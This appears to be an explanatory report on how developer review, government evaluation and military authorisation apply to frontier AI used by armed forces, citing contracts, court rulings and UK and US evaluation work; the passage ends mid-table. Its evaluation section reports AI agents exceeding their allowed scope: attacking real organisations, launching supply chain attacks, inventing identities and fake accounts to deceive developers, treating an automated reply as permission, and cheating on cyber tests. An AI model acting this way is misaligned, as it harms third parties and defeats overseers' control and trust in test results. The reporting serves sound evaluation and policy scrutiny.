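# Military Use of Frontier AI: The Order of Developer Review, Government Evaluation and Military Authorisation

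## The three decisions and who makes them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People can use them for many tasks that their developers never planned, and armed forces have adopted them quickly. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense ("the Department", which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. By July 2026 the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Department has also agreed with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", in the Department's words.

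Up to three bodies may judge a frontier AI model before a soldier or analyst uses it, each judging something different. In the developer review, the company that built the model tests it and decides whether it is fit to supply, to whom and on what terms. A state body may run a government evaluation, which measures the model's capabilities and dangers separately from any decision to use it in operations. Military authorisation is the decision by a responsible official or commander that a force may use a given system for a given purpose.

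These bodies know different things. In a January 2026 email that appears in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the company's proposed limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the company cannot see what the Department types into those models. A commander knows the mission and the rules that govern it, but had no part in training the models.

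In the United States, the evaluator's role is the least settled of the three. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes voluntary testing that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs under an executive order of June 2026, while OpenAI has suggested that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run federal tests. The choice matters because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which is also the customer.

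A review on any subject can be either binding, meaning it can stop a use, or advisory, meaning it only informs whoever decides. In 2021 the Department set out six tenets for responsible AI in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, stressed that a memo is "not a department instruction". Her team surveyed officials on ten of the Department's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects, several of them at an early stage, are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how much discretion an advisory standard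 leaves to the people who are supposed to apply it.

### One model, many uses

Before a state fields a new weapon, means or method of warfare, its legal review checks that the use would be lawful. Engineers design and test an anti-ship missile to hit ships, so the review has a specific use to examine. A frontier model has no single intended use. Anthropic lists strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the uses of its government models, and the terms it had agreed for defence work by January 2026 also allowed offensive cyber operations. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but does not describe what the model did in either.

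Each use of a model therefore needs its own approval, separate from approval of the model. Good results at summarising intelligence reports are weak evidence that a model can tell a combatant from a civilian in drone footage, and a commander who needs the summaries may have no legitimate reason to use the footage. Suppliers also distinguish between uses. Google signed an agreement for classified work, but in February it left a Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

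The Department holds that its contracts should permit any lawful use and that the state, rather than the developer, should choose among lawful purposes. A military or civilian official must still decide on each purpose.

### From training to the user

Who can still change or stop a model depends on how far it has progressed towards military use. The records of Anthropic's litigation against the Department describe that process for Claude in unusual detail.

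The process begins with training, which produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. For this reason, a Senate bill of October 2026 would require large AI contractors to tell the Department who has access to their weights and to report a theft within 72 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

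A model version is one fixed set of weights. The developer alone controls a version while it is in training. The developer also builds safeguards, the technical measures that limit what a model will do. Some are trained into the model, so the tendency to refuse a request is part of the weights and moves with them. Others are filters, separate programs that check prompts and answers and may block them.

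The next step is a government version of the model. The Department has used one, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It refuses less often when it handles classified material, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), it went through the same safety testing as the company's other models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial model in 2025 and met refusals that Anthropic then had to work around with its partners. On Claude Gov, the filter has been reduced to a monitor that records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

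That leaves the training and the usage policy, which is the part of the contract that restricts what a customer may do with the model. Anthropic's policy for defence work barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

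Claude then reached classified users largely through Maven, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir, and Anthropic has described the model as part of "mission workflows" there. Whoever builds the workflow decides which data and tools the model can reach. This gives the builder a lot of power, because a model with tools can carry out tasks as an agent, without a person directing each step. The platform operator can presumably also remove the model from the platform, which the developer cannot do from outside.

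A model needs security approval to enter a military network, and this review is binding. The Department sorts its cloud environments by Impact Level. Level 5 holds sensitive but unclassified data, level 6 holds data up to secret, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains, and level 7 lies above that. ChatGPT joined the list of tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). For each new Claude version, cloud providers and the Department ran their own security tests and evaluations before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised them.

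A level 6 network approval means that the environment can hold secret data. Whether a staff officer may ask the model to rank targets is a separate question, for military authorisation. This distinction may soon matter more. In October 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of commercial AI on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* (2026) reports that the study will consider a common authorisation across services and agencies. One approval would then open a model to many more users and purposes.

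Once the model is in place, the developer no longer controls that version. Its weights do not change, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed Claude. The Department can stop using the model at any time. After designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from defence systems on security grounds, the Department ordered its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.

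In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that the court relied on the training and on possible updates.

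The two accounts are largely compatible as descriptions of the technology. A developer cannot switch the model off during an operation, but it shapes each version before delivery. A new Claude version replaces the old one entirely, so it has to pass the Department's tests again. Those tests are the Department's opportunity to catch an unwelcome change, if they are good enough to detect it.

Other suppliers keep either more or less control after delivery. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates the filters itself and keeps cleared staff involved. By OpenAI's account, then, the developer can still change the safeguards while the military is using the model. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at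 the government's request. With an open model such as Nvidia's Nemotron, the user can inspect and modify the system directly, and the developer's technical control largely ends when it publishes the weights.

### Four kinds of use

How much these decisions matter depends on what the military wants to use the model for. Four kinds of use can be compared on a scale of how close the model's output comes to the use of force.

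| Kind of use | What the model does | Where the human decision lies |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Drafts, summarises and answers questions about routine business | Staff read the result and decide what to do with it |
| Intelligence analysis | Sorts and interprets information, chiefly about adversaries | An analyst judges the finding; others may act on it later |
| Operational support | Helps to plan or carry out an operation, including cyber operations and the proposal of targets | A responsible person approves the attack |
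| Weapons release | Identifies a target, determines that it meets the criteria for attack, and launches | People set the conditions beforehand; nobody approves the particular strike |

Many of the AI uses the Department has made public are office work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Army recruiters use a chatbot to find out which waiver an applicant needs. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, described a deployment in which Claude would itself classify an object as a military target and launch the strike. The court presented this as something the technology could do in warfare and did not find that anyone had done it.

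The kinds of use overlap. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026), Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagines a logistics office that gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each properly protected. When asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the model combines the files into an assessment of military weakness that no single file contained. Office work has then become intelligence work without anyone approving the change. Cyber operations are also hard to classify, because an agent that breaks into a network fires nothing but may take hundreds of steps that no person reviews. The fewer steps a person approves, the closer such a use comes to weapons release.

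The line between operational support and weapons release is the most disputed, partly because people disagree about what counts as a human decision. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts that appropriate human judgment need not cover every action a system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. It asks reviewers of targeting systems to consider the system's role in the process, how close it is to the use of force, and whether humans can manage it effectively. A system could satisfy those principles and still count as weapons release on the scale above, which depends on whether somebody approves the particular strike.

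OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model that runs on the device. That holds for a drone that has lost its data link. The argument is less convincing for a command centre with a good connection, where a model in the cloud could pass instructions to weapons elsewhere. Preventing that use depends on the contract terms and the filters.

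The Department divides its AI work more coarsely than this scale does, into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. Warfighting includes both a model that proposes a target and a model that attacks one. The scale does not capture the danger of mass surveillance of Americans, which uses the methods of intelligence analysis and is far from any weapon. It is dangerous because of who is being watched, and both Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as a red line.

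Separating the three decisions leaves three questions open. The first is what order they should come in. A commander who authorises a use before anyone has evaluated the model is relying on the supplier's claims, while an evaluator who waits for a stated purpose may hold up uses that carry little risk. The second is what happens when a developer, an evaluator or a commander refuses, or misses a deadline while an operation is under way. Without a fallback rule fixed in advance, the outcome depends on who has more leverage at the time. The third is whether the company, the evaluator, the commander or the state is accountable when a model that passed every review contributes to an unlawful death.

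## The developer's review: what it can and cannot settle

The developer reviews a frontier model first because nobody else has it yet. The company measures what the model can do, tests its safeguards, decides whether to release it, and then agrees terms with each kind of customer. It considers military needs mainly at the end, so when it negotiates with an armed force, most of its evidence comes from tests it designed with the public in mind.

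### Testing and release

The capability tests follow each developer's published framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework sets thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network, and compare its performance with the threshold. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could create new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

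All three frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and OpenAI's and Google's also cover cyberattacks. The system cards that the companies publish with new models largely report on the same categories. The frameworks are meant to find out whether a model would help somebody cause a catastrophe. None has a threshold for military tasks such as identifying a target or estimating how many civilians an attack would kill, so a model could stay below every threshold and still mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

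Companies may also run military tests that they do not publish. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The documents concern contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Department signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The contracts allowed the Department to give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on missions and threats. A company could use that material to test its model on military problems, but the provision does not show that any did.

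Tests for public danger and tests for military use are most alike in cyber operations. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reported that Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, wanted companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Yet Anthropic's terms for defence work permitted offensive cyber operations. The same test result can be a reason for a company to keep a model from the public and for a military customer to buy it. The test shows how capable the model is, but the company must decide separately who should have that capability.

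Safeguard tests have a related weakness. Testers try to obtain forbidden help by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and they count how often the model or its filters fail to stop them. The results depend on what the model is supposed to refuse, which differs for military users. An analyst studying an adversary's nerve agents, for example, needs answers that a company would withhold from a stranger. Once the developer trains a version to refuse less, the commercial version's results no longer apply to it.

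The Department has pressed for fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document that calls for a custom OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both parties signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the first document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that it was a draft, that the company rejected the clause and that the Department removed it, which would still mean the Department had asked for it.

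A company can also release a model in stages, and may judge it fit for the public while still judging it unfit for a classified network. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and in April 2026 it announced a programme for defensive cybersecurity work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI decided separately about classified networks and held back from them at first because, it explains, "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready".

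### What the company knows and what it cannot see

The developer's best evidence is about how a model fails, because the developer chose the training data, ran the training and saw what went wrong in earlier versions. Language models can act against their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and both risks grow when a model works as an agent with little supervision. Outside testers may find such failures too, but the developer has a better idea of where to look.

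Anthropic drew on this knowledge for both limits it insisted on, though not equally. Amodei, its chief executive, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Other people can check this claim about performance, and a better model could make it obsolete. His case against mass surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But he also argued that AI allows surveillance which existing law "was not written to address", and engineers have no special authority on that point. A company may still decline to supply a model for such a reason, but that is a choice about its own conduct, and its test results do not settle the matter for anyone else.

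The company knows least about what happens after delivery. It does not know the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom a force may use violence. It also cannot tell whether a commander has a better alternative to the model. An error rate that looks alarming in a laboratory might still be lower than that of tired analysts doing the same job at night. The Department is better placed to judge this because it compares the model's answers with those of humans when it evaluates new Claude versions.

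A supplier may know little about how its tools are used. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. The Intercept reports that he did not know.

The tools available on military networks may also differ from those in a developer's tests. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The Department's GenAI.mil platform could not reach the official's inbox or connect to other software. This is one person's estimate about office work, but access to tools affects other uses too. A developer's results describe a model with the tools its testers supplied, while a military user may have fewer tools or some the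 developer has never tried.

Contracts and clearances can narrow the gap. OpenAI's agreement allows its engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. Cleared employees can therefore learn a good deal about how the military works, but they are presumably not allowed to share much of it with the uncleared colleagues who train the next model.

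### The government version of Claude

The court order of August 2026 gives the fullest public account of what happens to a developer's protections when a model goes to the military. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, filters that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy.

Claude Gov had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's commercial models. Its filter only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read, and the usage policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The two remaining prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, depended only on the contract.

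Because Anthropic could not read the scores, it had to rely on the Department, its platform partners or the press to learn of a breach of the contract, and it could not object to a breach it did not know about. If the Department keeps the scores, they could still help an investigator reconstruct a misuse.

Training could fill only part of this gap. A request to match a list of names against phone records may look the same whether the names belong to foreign agents or American protesters. Refusing all such requests will obstruct lawful intelligence work, and accepting them all will sometimes assist unlawful surveillance. The refusals that troubled the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that later ruled for the Department, are a crude way to enforce a contract term, because whether a request breaks it depends on facts outside the prompt.

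The Department worked under these terms for about a year. It approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no record that the Department had identified a supply chain risk before March 2, 2026. The arrangement ended after Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions. By September 10, according to Michael, the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers.

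### Four companies' terms

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose with no further limits set by the developer. The companies that had won the 2025 contracts got different terms, and the limits that remain have different bases.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | What the limits rest on |
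|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the break in 2026 | Mass surveillance prohibited | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Contract alone |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Intentional domestic surveillance prohibited, including with purchased data | Model may not direct weapons independently where law or policy requires human control | Contract tied to existing law, with filters that OpenAI runs |
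| Google, April 2026, as reported | "Not intended" for mass surveillance without human oversight | "Not intended" for autonomous weapons without human oversight | Contract wording without a veto, and existing law |
| xAI, February 2026, as reported | No company limit reported | No company limit reported | Existing law |

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also accepted the words "all lawful purposes". Tech Policy Press asked how an administration that had denounced Anthropic's restrictions could accept the same ones with stronger enforcement. The wording probably explains much of this. Anthropic's prohibition applied whatever the law said, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

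That condition matters a great deal because the law requires little. Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth, points out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The Department's own directive, which it can rewrite, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

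OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its terms. The contract language it has published only partly supports this. The sentence about testing weapons before deployment cites the directive by date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions law, regulation and policy without a date. If the Department relaxed its rules, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version applied.

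OpenAI tightened its terms on surveillance within days. The first published text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An addition of March 2 bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys. The addition came with an assurance that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

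The ban on using purchased data is probably the part of OpenAI's contract that goes furthest beyond existing law. Warren writes that the Department regularly acquires large commercial datasets with personal information about Americans, and she fears that an any-lawful-use standard could let it abuse them. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's terms still leave a gap for information about Americans that turns up in a search for somebody else. Warren has asked the Department whether its contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

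OpenAI's stronger claim to an advantage over Anthropic concerns enforcement. It runs and updates the filters itself, and says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A filter could probably recognise an attempt to compile dossiers on named American citizens, but it would have more trouble determining whether a set of coordinates will go to an officer for approval or straight to a weapon. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It is unclear whether it has milder remedies, because the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract.

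Google's reported terms are weaker, though they come from an account in The Information that Reuters could not verify. According to The Jerusalem Post, both sides state that Google's system is "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that it should not be used for either without appropriate human oversight and control. A Google spokesman affirmed the same principle, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and requires it to help adjust its filters at the government's request.

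The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the deal has none of the carve-outs Anthropic wanted, which is a fair description of its effect. The parties have recorded a shared understanding of proper use, but Google apparently has no power to stop a lawful operation that departs from it. Google's technical safeguards also offer little protection if the customer can ask for changes to them.

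The public record on xAI is even shorter. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement in February, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems*, cites Axios as reporting that the company accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The documents that The Intercept obtained on xAI and Google have no section on oversight, but this is weak evidence about the companies' classified work because The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts for that work in September.

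### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold secret and more sensitive data. It states one condition of use, "lawful operational use", and includes no contract text.

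The list extends well beyond companies with a record of reviewing frontier models. Reflection signed before it had publicly released a model, so there were no public test results at the time. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing infrastructure that models run on. A cloud provider that hosts another company's model may understand its own security well but know very little about the model's failure modes.

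Several of the companies said that the military would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to TechSpot, the Department maintained that such uses would be illegal and that companies should trust its oversight. The claim of illegality is hard to reconcile with the fact that no statute bans autonomous weapons. If a company relies on the Department's assurance, the limit on how its technology is used is no stronger than the Department's policy.

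In July Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's February language remained, and whether any company had received narrower terms than the Department had offered Anthropic. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' public statements match their contracts.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits questions such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One difficulty is that a contract protects the people who signed it. An American whose data the military analyses, or a civilian near a target, takes no part in the negotiation and usually cannot read the contract.

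### Can a seller judge its own product?

A company that earns money from a model has a reason to find it fit for sale. The 2025 military contracts commit the companies to "risk forecasting" exercises for the Department. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She regards self-reporting as a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment.

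The history of company policy gives her some support. OpenAI and Meta once prohibited military use of their models, but both had dropped the ban by late 2024, when they were pursuing defence work (Fortune, 2024). Google dropped its own restriction on weapons and surveillance in 2025. A company can have good reasons to change its policy, including a more dangerous world, but all of these changes also opened a market.

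Competition adds to the pressure. At a meeting in February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. In September, Michael praised the replacements because users on Maven, Palantir's military platform, liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. He may well judge quality in other ways too. But if buyers reward speed and compliance, a developer that reports an awkward failure risks losing work to a competitor that searched less hard for failures. Employees can push the other way. More than 560 at Google urged their chief executive to refuse classified military work, hours before news of the company's deal came out.

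Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, since it gave up military revenue to keep two restrictions. By its own estimate, not a court's, it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The case shows that a developer can act against its immediate financial interest, but it is less clear that the refusal hurt its business overall. Anthropic reports that weekly use of Claude for Government has grown about eightfold since February, though Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified the figure. A reputation for caution can have commercial value, so even a refusal may be self-interested.

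Khlaaf also cites disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, which she takes as a reason to doubt that such firms should help build the guardrails. The incidents show that a developer can fail to contain its own test. The disclosures also show that companies sometimes report embarrassing facts, some of which outsiders might have struggled to establish alone.

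Independent testing would reduce the conflict of interest, but testers would still depend on the developer. Before release, outsiders can test a closed model only if the company gives them access. They may also need a version with its safeguards switched off, since a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user would later bring out. After delivery, the customer can run its own tests. The Department and its cloud providers try each new Claude version on prompts that imitate real tasks, but these tests show only how the model behaves. They have to ask the developer what data shaped the model and which failures the company has already seen.

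A large buyer can require an answer as a condition of the sale. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that guidance the Department issued in autumn 2026 lets acquisition officials ask suppliers about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the model's intended use and risk. The guidance is meant to check that language models are factually accurate and ideologically neutral. The Department could use the same method to ask for a developer's record of failures on tasks that resemble targeting, and then test for those failures itself.

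## Government evaluation before a model is released or fielded

A government evaluator neither builds the frontier models it tests nor profits from their sale. It may also have classified intelligence about the attacks hostile states are attempting, which companies rarely have. But in the United States and the United Kingdom, the main evaluator gets access to an unreleased closed model only if the developer offers it, and it cannot stop a release.

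### The US centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after renegotiating the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let CAISI test models before public release and assess them again afterwards.

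By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers also hand over versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified environments. The model an armed force receives may be closer to a version with reduced safeguards than to the public product, as Claude Gov showed. In a classified setting, testers can presumably use real intelligence about an adversary's methods, though they may be unable to publish what they find.

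CAISI has little authority and has had little stability. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that CAISI cannot restrict a model and is underfunded. One director left after four days in the spring of 2026, and his successor resigned within months. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's summary, puts the budget at $10 million a year. It also says that CAISI has halted its regular public assessments and that staff now report informally to a White House office.

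If that account is right, outsiders can no longer tell how much testing CAISI does. The center does still contribute to public guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, which the center worked on with two security agencies under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

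### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science ministry, also relies on voluntary access, but it regularly publishes results. It measures cyber skills with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, and it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks but completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A model may have most of the separate skills and still fail to combine them, so the ranges better indicate how it would perform in an operation.

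AISI's testers also attack safeguards. Between two generations of models, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's rules) rose from minutes to several hours. They could still find a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results come from a trends report that deliberately makes no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In this report's terms, AISI's review is advisory.

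In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2026 they worked together again to examine Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. Evaluators can test a model with public weights without the developer's permission.

AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that agents solve harder tasks when testers allow them more computing power. A test score may therefore overstate a model's ability because the model cheated, or understate it because testers allowed too little computing power. Somebody has to read what the model did to find out whether either happened.

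Testing can also cause harm. In one 2026 exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges. It gave the agents a live internet connection so they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The prompt listed the networks they could attack, but some agents took action against real people and organisations. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and it ran a later test of the same kind without internet access, which is safer but makes the agents less realistic attackers.

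### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. Before the model's public release, testers gave it security work in a simulated environment and switched off its classifiers, the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They then checked whether the model launched supply chain attacks on software outside the scope of the task. Such an attack corrupts a piece of software to reach the people who depend on it.

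Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack in full in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

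AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission beforehand, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

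The percentages measure skill as well as willingness. Sol might have attempted some of the same attacks and failed, which would make Astra look worse by comparison. Skill probably does not explain all of the difference, because Astra also carried out unsanctioned activities more often, and posting a comment from a fake account takes little skill.

OpenAI got a more favourable result for the same model. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two results are compatible because ordinary coding gives a model few opportunities to attack anything. A force that wants an agent for cyber operations should give more weight to AISI's result, while OpenAI's is more relevant to a logistics office that wants help with its software.

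The simulation is good evidence that Astra can exceed its authority unprompted and that a vague reply may be enough to encourage it. It does not show how often this would happen on a military network. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that it was in a simulation. A classified network may also lack access to public code, and a human supervisor could refuse a request for permission outright. In one respect the test was closer to military conditions than to commercial ones, because it had no blocking filter and a government version may not have one either.

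A later AISI test of ability, published in December, used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research domain in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

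The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a configuration error let the models reach protected services directly. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

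### Executive Order 14409

Worry about cyberattacks grew after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and it also prompted the American attempt to make pre-release testing routine. After weeks of argument over drafts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 2, on defence, requires agencies to protect their own networks and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help bodies such as rural hospitals obtain security tools, including highly capable models where appropriate. Section 3, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers evaluation.

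| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 3, opening | The Treasury, the Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) have 60 days to carry out the section, consulting NIST and others |
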